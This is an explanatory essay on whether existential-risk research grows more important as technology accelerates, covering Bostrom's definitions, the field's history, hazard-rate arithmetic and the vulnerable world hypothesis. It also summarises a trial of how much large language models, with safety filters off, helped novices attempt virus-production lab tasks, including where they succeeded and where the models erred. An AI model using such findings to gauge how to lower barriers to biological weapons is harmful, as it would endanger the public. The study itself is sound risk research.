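# Will the study of existential risk matter more as science and technology speed up?

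## What is the existential-risk field, and what would it mean for its importance to grow?

The existential-risk field is a small community of researchers, institutes and funders who study events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Philosophers, computer scientists, biologists and scholars of disaster work in it, mostly at a few wealthy universities and research centres in Britain, the United States and Scandinavia. They study risks including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, climate change and asteroid impacts. Since the field took shape in the early 2000s, many of its members have argued that it matters more as science and technology speed up, because new technologies bring new dangers and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about technology and partly on what "importance" means.

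### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the whole world, from which recovery may be possible. The same cause can lead to either. An engineered virus would be an existential catastrophe if it left no survivors, and a global catastrophe if it killed a tenth of the world's people, some 800 million, and then died out.

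Most of the field starts from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. Such a disaster would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the damage must be permanent, Bostrom counted a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from both. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be existential.

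Extinction is only one of the outcomes Bostrom had in mind. He called sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", people live on but permanently lose the chance to develop into something beyond present humanity. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a tiny part of what was desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses everything worth having.

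Bostrom's definition assumes a view of what humanity ought to become. It counts a comfortable world whose technology had permanently stopped advancing as a catastrophe, even though many people would be content to live there. In arguments about speed, a permanent halt to technology therefore cannot count as the safe option under this definition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of the subject, instead defines existential catastrophe as extinction or an "equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare", which would not cover a world that had stopped advancing but remained content.

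In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed another definition, which counts any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres 2024), Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to include cases such as a global totalitarian state that oppresses its citizens for a time and then collapses. Expected value falls sharply when such a regime takes hold, even if luck later restores it.

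Other critics think the threshold for calling a risk existential is in the wrong place. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set it needlessly high, so that mass planetary suffering is not "existential" if the species survives. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection when he wrote that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor.

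How much worse extinction is than a lesser catastrophe depends on whether future people count. If only harm to living people counts, extinction is roughly ten times as bad as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a lesser disaster that is far more probable may deserve more attention. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann takes this side, and she wants the field to study slow, messy problems such as topsoil loss, overfishing and scarce fresh water. If future people count as well, the difference is much larger. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years.

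### From the atomic scientists to *The Precipice*

Novelists wrote about human extinction before scientists studied it. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, in which a plague empties the world, appeared in 1826. Organised scientific concern began with the atomic bomb. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945, and the first issue came out four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Beard and Bronson, 2023, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*). In 1947 the Doomsday Clock appeared on its cover, with hands that show how close the *Bulletin* judges the world to be to destroying itself. Its editor moved them from seven minutes before midnight to three after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and they went to two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons.

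In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward and did background work for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

These scientists mostly studied one danger at a time: fallout, then pesticides, then population, then, in the 1980s, the soot from burning cities that could cause a "nuclear winter". Beard and Torres date the field itself to Bostrom's 2002 paper, because it treated such dangers as a single class and asked how much they would harm the long-run future. Its abstract begins "Because of accelerating technological progress", so the claim that this acceleration makes the subject urgent is as old as the field.

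A year later the cosmologist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, which covered artificial intelligence, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. He estimated that civilisation had about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think the estimate has little scientific value, but they credit it with drawing scholars and the public to the subject.

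In 2005 Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. The risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2018. In 2020 Ord, an Oxford philosopher, made the field's case to general readers in *The Precipice*.

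Beard and Torres divide this history up to 2020 into three successive waves, though the waves overlap and many scholars have moved between them. They place themselves in the third wave, which is relevant when they list the limits of the first two. The founders of the field were largely transhumanists, people who want technology to carry humanity beyond its biological limits, and they leaned towards the utilitarian view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. They thought a catastrophe would be bad mainly because it would prevent a vast future. They traced each danger from its trigger to its final effect and looked for a step where it could be stopped.

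After 2009 the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, brought new people and much funding into the field. It also brought longtermism, the view that people who want to help as many others as possible should attend to the future, because most people who will ever live will live then. When Beard and Torres wrote, they believed that a large share of the field's scholars, perhaps a majority, held this view.

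More recently, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have shifted their attention from the events that could trigger a catastrophe to the vulnerability of the societies those events strike. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, point out that even small shocks have brought down vulnerable civilisations in the past. If they are right, a list of deadly inventions leaves out part of the danger, because the risk depends on the condition of food supplies and governments as well as the pace of invention.

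### Putting a number on the danger

The hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Suppose it is 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving one year is then 99.9%, and the chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%. That leaves about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. At 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 18%, a little less than double, because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

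Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw the hazard rate as a curve and define cumulative risk as the area beneath it. If $X$ is the cumulative risk up to some date, the chance of surviving to that date is

$$S = e^{-X}$$

A century at 0.1% a year gives a cumulative risk of $X = 0.1$ and a survival chance of about 90.5%. Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. After a thousand years at the same rate, it reaches 1 and the chance of survival falls to about 37%. After ten thousand years, that chance is below one in 20,000.

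A constant hazard rate, however small, makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. A long future requires the rate to fall towards zero fast enough. If a rate of 0.1% a year halved every century, the yearly risks would never add up to more than 0.2, and humanity would have about an 82% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that the present is a dangerous period of this kind, which safety will follow.

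The rates in these examples are illustrations. We can't estimate the true rate from historical records because an existential catastrophe has never happened, but we can estimate an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the record of large natural disasters and how long other mammal species typically survive to put the natural hazard rate below one in 870,000 a year. A total rate of 0.1% a year would be at least 870 times as high, and nearly all of it would have to come from human activity.

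The evidence on man-made dangers is much thinner. Beard and Bronson mention a 2013 estimate that the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 were 61%, or about 1.4% a year. They add that the real chance may never be known. A nuclear war also need not be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom held that decisions must still rest on the best subjective estimate. He counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know it could not have. An estimate of the danger can therefore rise or fall because the world has changed, or only because people have learned more about it.

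Technology can produce two kinds of risk. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, every year that nuclear arsenals exist brings another chance that someone will use them. Transition risk comes once, when people develop or introduce a new technology, and the worry about the burning atmosphere concerned a risk of this kind. A world that stopped inventing would avoid further transition risk but would still face its existing state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise earlier economic models for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

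### Three things that "importance" can mean

The prediction that the study of existential risk will matter more could mean that the danger will grow, as measured by the hazard rate and cumulative risk. It could also mean that the marginal value of work against the danger will rise, so that one more researcher or one more million dollars would do more good, given what others are already doing. Or it could mean that the field itself will gain staff, money, and influence on governments and companies. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

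In a hypothetical example, the risk of existential catastrophe over a century is 10%, few people work on it, and a new research programme would remove a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Then a dangerous technology arrives and the risk doubles to 20%. Alarmed governments hire thousands of scientists, who do the most useful work first, so the same programme would now remove only one five-hundredth of the risk, or 0.04 percentage points. The risk has doubled, but the marginal value of the programme has fallen by more than half. The field itself may or may not have grown, depending on whether the new scientists joined its institutes or went to work in ministries unaware of it.

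The effective altruists' priorities show the same gap in practice. They compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Beard and Torres report that this led many of them to put AI safety first without necessarily believing that AI was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. The problem looked neglected and tractable, especially compared with nuclear security and climate change, so they expected their money and effort to go further there. Beard and Torres expect frequent disasters to make existential risk better known to the public and less neglected by scholars. If so, disasters that persuade people of the danger could also reduce what each additional scholar contributes.

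The size of the field has not always matched the level of danger. The Doomsday Clock was set at two minutes to midnight in 1953, when no existential-risk institute existed. In 1991 it was set at 17 minutes, the furthest from midnight it has ever been, and the institutes began to open in the following decades. The clock records a judgement, not a measurement, but that judgement would have to be very wrong for the field to have grown in step with the nuclear danger. Money from effective altruists better explains when the field grew.

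A small field can also have influence. In 1983, Sagan and four colleagues published the study that made nuclear winter famous, and he campaigned on it in magazines. Mikhail Gorbachev later told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. One statesman's compliment is weak evidence, but Sagan and his colleagues did not have a field of thousands of researchers supporting them.

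Danger can also turn out to be lower than informed people expect. President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Only ten have ever built their own, and South Africa has since given them up. Beard and Bronson give scientists and campaigners part of the credit. To the extent that they are right, the work was very valuable because it reduced the danger, and judging its importance by the danger that remained would underrate it.

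The list of known dangers can grow even when the overall danger does not. Geologists recognised only in recent decades that supervolcanoes could threaten people everywhere. That discovery gave the field another subject without changing the hazard rate. A new technology that lets a small group build a lethal virus would also add a subject, but it would raise the hazard rate.

This distinction helps in interpreting the field's own claims. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the field as at a crossroads, with many risks growing more urgent and the field gaining more attention and more chances to influence how the world responds. These are claims about danger and influence. Even if both are true, a researcher who joined in 2022 could have had less left to contribute than one who joined in 2005, or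 could have had more if governments had become more willing to listen by then.

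## Why might faster technological change make catastrophe more likely?

There are four main arguments that faster technological change makes catastrophe more likely. Inventors may stumble on something ruinous before anyone recognizes the danger. Cheaper and more powerful tools may put mass destruction within reach of many more people. Governments may not speed up as inventions arrive faster. And people may have fewer small accidents to learn from before a large one, or may face a new weapon before anyone has built a defence against it. All four arguments concern the size of the danger, and each rests on premises that critics can challenge.

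### Inventions that nobody can take back

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known version of the worry about unforeseen discoveries. He compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck rather than careful policy.

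Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to make one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept that secret for long. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the knowledge. If a government had banned nuclear physics, every excluded student would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Police could then have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs, and a few hundred bombers could have destroyed hundreds of cities.

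From this case he builds the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, he says, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

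"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but mostly uses this lower threshold of global catastrophe, so someone who accepts the hypothesis need not expect extinction. He calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false.

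Nick Bostrom describes four ways a civilisation can be vulnerable. In one, so many people can use a destructive technology, such as an easily made nuclear bomb, that some of them will. The danger depends on both how easy the technology is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if they could spend that year making a germ that killed billions, a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

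Vulnerability can also come from incentives. By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to retaliate after any nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not find all of its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation, and each side's fear of a first strike could have started a war that neither wanted. Incentives can also cause catastrophe when many actors, none of whom could do much harm alone, each have reasons to do a little. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, in which ordinary driving, farming and heating would lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three.

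The remaining kind of vulnerability is a hidden flaw. In 1954 American scientists expected Castle Bravo, a test of a thermonuclear bomb, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium inside would not take part in the reaction. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier wartime one, which had correctly shown that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

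This does not yet show that speed is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one major invention in a thousand is a black ball and that people make ten major inventions a year. The hazard rate is about 1% a year. At 20 inventions a year, it is about 2%. But the chance of getting safely through the next 500 inventions is about 61% in both cases, and the faster world just reaches the end of them in 25 years instead of 50. Speed changes the total risk only if people use the time between inventions to make themselves safer. They might, for example, build better treaties and policing in 50 years but not in 25. The urn is therefore an argument against speed only if we also assume that institutions are slow.

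The urn image can also mislead. In an online discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one reader complained that it makes disaster look inevitable if progress continues, while granting that Bostrom does not claim this. Disaster is inevitable in the long run in the example above, as it is under any constant hazard rate, but it never comes if the urn has no black balls. Nobody can look inside humanity's urn to check whether it has any.

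Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that invention is not a random draw, because engineers develop each technology from neighbouring ones through steps they can explain and justify. He thinks researchers could therefore map which inventions lead to which, like the "tech tree" in some computer games, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who can find the fault in a car with tens of thousands of parts using only a rough mental picture of how they fit together.

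The mechanic, though, works on a car that already exists and has broken down. Ćirković grants a critic's point that the biggest threats may be very hard to model, but answers that anyone who calls the mapping impossible bears the burden of proof. That does not show the mapping can work. A map would also recreate Szilard's dilemma, since whoever publishes the location of a black ball tells everyone where to look. Still, foresight sometimes succeeds. The Manhattan Project checked whether the atmosphere would burn because Edward Teller, one of its physicists, thought of the possibility three years before the first test. A partial map would be worth having if it prompted a few more such checks.

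### Destructive power in more hands

An older account attributes technology's growing danger to the scale of human activity more than to unlucky discoveries. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped develop nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, set it out in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He observed that people had mostly used faster machines and communications to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits set the pace of most activities. Their states, companies and armies grew as a result. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was room for this growth, and expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1955, human activities had grown to nearly the scale of the Earth, which left little room for further expansion.

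The effect appeared first in war. He wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and that only Russia could survive one. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Small improvements in nuclear weapons might decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

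Von Neumann saw no way to keep the good technologies and ban the bad ones, because the same techniques serve both. Secrecy had kept military science separate from open science for only perhaps five years at a time. A lasting ban would need a world authority so effective that the underlying political problem would already have gone away. However, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggests that even a few years' lead for protective technology could be valuable if powerful AI is close. Von Neumann recommended only patience, flexibility, intelligence and a long series of small, correct decisions.

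His record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be changing the climate on purpose, perhaps as a weapon. Neither has happened. But he also noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, long before most people had heard of the idea. He refused to predict whether the tensions he described would lead to war by 1980. The superpowers did not fight a nuclear war by then, so his "maturing crisis" was at least survivable.

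Von Neumann worried about what would happen when more states acquired modern weapons. Fear of individuals and small groups became prominent in later work, including Rees's *Our Final Century* and Bostrom's essay on the urn. Bostrom reasons that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so if enough people have the means, a few will also have the motive. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda, for example, both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

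Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of capable people matters. Let $n$ be the number of actors able to cause a disaster and $p$ the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If ten actors are able to cause a disaster, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a disaster is about 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century. If a new technology raises the number of such actors to 10,000, each no more dangerous than before, the chance rises to about 9.5% a year, and a disaster becomes more likely than not within seven years.

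A defence that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts brings the figure back to 0.01%, while one that stops 99 of every 100 leaves it at about 0.1%, ten times the original level. Each further tenfold rise in the number of capable actors requires a tenfold cut in the share of attempts that get through, so with a million capable actors the defence would have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000. On this account, fast technological change is dangerous if it increases the number of capable actors faster than others can improve the defence.

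The example treats $p$ as a constant, but it probably varies. The first ten people able to do something dangerous might be senior scientists in guarded laboratories, while the next 10,000 might be more reckless, or might be students with ordinary plans. Ćirković warns against treating would-be destroyers as a fixed group. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of them, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

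A novel is weak evidence about the causes of terrorism, and the claim that a significant fraction of such people come from totalitarianism still needs figures to support it. But his wider point is consistent with the arithmetic. If deradicalisation halved each person's chance of attacking, the yearly risk from 10,000 capable actors would fall from about 9.5% to 4.9%, the same reduction as from halving the number of actors.

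The value of $n$ is also debatable. Access to information about a difficult procedure does not enable everyone to carry it out, because much of the skill required is never written down. Biology offers a way to test how much this unwritten skill matters.

### What happened when novices tried laboratory biology

Clancy considers engineered viruses the clearest current example of destructive power becoming available to more people. He cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, who argued that the main obstacle to making such weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work. For nuclear terrorism, a primary obstacle has been access to materials. A skill barrier could fall quickly if software could teach the skill, which is why large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, entered the debate. Soice and colleagues suggested in a 2023 paper that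 people with harmful aims could learn from these models. Critics objected that the paper had not compared the models with an ordinary search engine.

A randomised trial has since made that comparison. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety filters for dangerous topics were off.

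The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

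The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. The statistical range for the success rate with AI ran from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

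Other results suggested some benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

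However, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because hand skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial counts against the idea that mid-2025 models turned ordinary people into capable virologists. Raising the number of capable people from 10 to 10,000 is a thousandfold change, far larger than an improvement of 1.4 times, though improvements at several stages of a project could compound. But the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect on the whole sequence of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and both were far lower. At the observed rates,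 the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

However, more than half of the novices in the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, though experts had expected this to be hard because it depends on unwritten skill. Nine people across both groups completed all three central tasks in eight weeks. The need for unwritten skill may be a weaker barrier than the objection implies, at least for people who already have a stocked laboratory. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up the equipment and combine the steps, all of which the trial left out.

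The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. They mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, which was one of the weak points in the trial. Novices are also becoming more practised with AI, and tools that automate laboratory work could reduce the need for manual skill. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with current models, and enough participants to detect a change, to show whether the modest effect of 2025 has grown. Higher scores on written biology tests would not show this, because the 2025 models already outperformed experts on such tests.

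### Institutions that keep their old pace

The argument from slow institutions would hold even if nobody wished to do harm. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by asking the reader to imagine that every discovery and upheaval between 1925 and 2025 had happened within ten years. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926, and engineers would have tested the first atomic bomb around 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929.

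If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the talks, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

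Faster research would not by itself have shortened the real crisis to 31 hours, because its length depended largely on ships, messages and the willingness of two leaders to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a perfectly even speed-up would change nothing, since people would think and act ten times faster too, so their argument depends on the speed-up being uneven. In their second version of the thought experiment, technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of the time to understand each new development, which would make serious mistakes more likely.

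The same effect appears in ordinary regulation. Suppose a legislature needs five years to write rules for a new technology. If technology advances at ten times the usual pace, fifty years' worth of other inventions arrive in that time instead of five, and the rules may be obsolete before they take effect. The argument from the urn depends on an unstated premise, that laws, treaties and inspections don't improve faster when inventions come faster. If that is true, people face each new technology with less protection than they would have had at the slower pace.

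MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to cause such a compression by doing the work of human researchers. Whether progress is speeding up is a separate question. Von Neumann used the same premise about human limits in 1955. He argued that because human reactions stay at a fixed pace, faster machines had led to larger operations. Once those operations span the Earth, he wrote, expansion can no longer absorb more acceleration.

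The best reply is that whatever speeds up research might speed up government too. AI could summarise evidence, draft rules, test policies in simulations and check compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a great deal, but doubt that this would be enough, because people would still have to understand and approve the decisions, and elections and court cases follow schedules that software cannot shorten. Letting AI make the decisions would remove the delay, but it would also remove the human check that justified the delay. They claim only that a compressed century would bring problems people should prepare for, not that it would be worse than an ordinary one.

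### Less practice, and attack before defence

People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by experiencing many of them. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because a society that suffers an existential catastrophe has no chance to apply the lesson. The laws, habits and fears that people acquired from recoverable disasters may also be a poor guide to a kind they have never seen.

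This is true of the catastrophe itself, but many dangers have smaller versions that people can learn from. Minor asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate the chance of a huge one, as Bostrom acknowledged, and the Castle Bravo nuclear test showed weapons designers that they had misunderstood lithium. Faster technological change shortens the time between a small accident and the first opportunity for a large one. Regulators who need five years to act on a warning will be in time if a far more powerful version of the technology arrives in ten years, but not if it arrives in one.

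A dangerous technology may also arrive before the protection against it. In 2002 Bostrom expected this of molecular nanotechnology, because he thought bacteria-sized self-copying robots would be much easier to build than a worldwide defence against them. No one has built such robots, so the example remains speculative. He also gave a real biological example, in which Australian researchers working on a mouse contraceptive accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

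Uneven acceleration could give attackers a greater advantage over defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as computational biology, more than fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as drug development. A company has to show that a medicine is safe and works before selling it, while someone designing a weapon does not have to meet such a requirement. If AI sped up the design of both medicines and weapons but clinical trials stayed as slow as before, attackers would gain more.

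It does not follow that more investment must keep helping the attacker. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have studied how the balance between offence and defence changes as investment grows, and a simple model shows why the balance can turn around. Imagine a computer program with 100 security flaws. An attacker and a defender search it independently, each with the same chance $p$ of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw that it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, so the expected number is

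$$100 \times p \times (1 - p)$$

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds a tenth of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds half, then falls to nine if each finds nine tenths and to about one at 99%. Growing investment on both sides therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Early on, a society would see attacks getting easier and might wrongly conclude that the trend will never end. It might also suffer its worst attack before further investment begins to favour the defender.

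The model leaves out time. It assumes a fixed stock of flaws and a defender who can repair every flaw at once. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a separate article on military technology, von Neumann warned that a defender with an answer to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks would also have to produce the right answer almost as soon as the trick appeared. A software company can sometimes come close, because it can send a repair to millions of machines within hours. A new vaccine takes longer because it has to pass through trials, factories and clinics, and a contagious virus can spread in the meantime.

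## Is scientific and technological progress speeding up?

There is little sign that progress is speeding up across science and the economy as a whole, and the best-known studies suggest that each advance now takes more work than it once did. Artificial intelligence is the clear exception, because the best systems have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. The main dispute is whether AI will speed up progress elsewhere. AI could supply an enormous amount of research labour, but research also needs experiments, and most inventions change little until many people use them.

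### What "speeding up" could mean

People who disagree about the pace of progress are often measuring different things. Some measure research output, such as papers and patents, while others measure research productivity, the amount of progress per researcher. Others measure capability, which is what the best available tools can do, such as how many transistors engineers can fit on a chip. Still others measure diffusion, which is how widely and intensively people use those tools. A country could publish twice as many papers while each researcher achieved half as much and its best chips kept improving at the same rate.

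The argument that faster progress brings danger depends mostly on how fast technological capabilities grow compared with laws and defences. Scientific papers matter only if they lead to powerful technology. The spread of technology matters because it gives more people access to dangerous tools, but also because it brings vaccines and software fixes into use.

Growth at a constant percentage rate can look like acceleration. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, each doubling adds as many transistors as chips already had, but the growth rate stays the same. A regulator that takes five years to act will face chips with almost six times as many transistors as when it started, whether it started in 1980 or 2000. If the doubling time shrank to one year, the chips would have 32 times as many. A slow institution falls further behind than before only if the doubling time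 shrinks. Steady growth can still be dangerous, because it eventually reaches any fixed threshold, such as the ability to build a germ that kills billions.

### More researchers for each step

Economists can separate the growth that comes from hiring more researchers from the growth that comes from each researcher achieving more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

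$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

If a field grows at a constant rate while its workforce expands, its research productivity must be falling. The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The paper reports the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms, and estimates that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

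A fall that steep means research effort has to grow by more than 5% a year just to keep growth constant. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort worldwide is growing by about 4% a year. The two figures cover different groups of researchers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress is holding steady or slowing.

How progress is measured affects this result. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. A team that goes from a thousand transistors to two thousand adds a thousand, while a team that goes from a billion to two billion adds a billion. Their percentage growth is the same, so if the second team had 18 times as many members, each contributed far less by that measure. But each added tens of thousands of times more transistors. Neither measure shows how dangerous the resulting technology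 is. Chips kept improving through decades of falling research productivity because companies kept hiring researchers, so the finding is evidence against acceleration but not evidence that capability has stalled.

Another line of work asks whether discoveries have become less original. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They assumed that a disruptive work makes people stop citing what came before it. For each work they took the later papers that cited it, or cited anything in its reference list, and calculated

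$$CD = \frac{a - b}{a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of later papers that cite only the work, $b$ the number that cite both the work and its references, and $c$ the number that cite only the references. If $a$ is 60 and $b$ and $c$ are each 20, the score is 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

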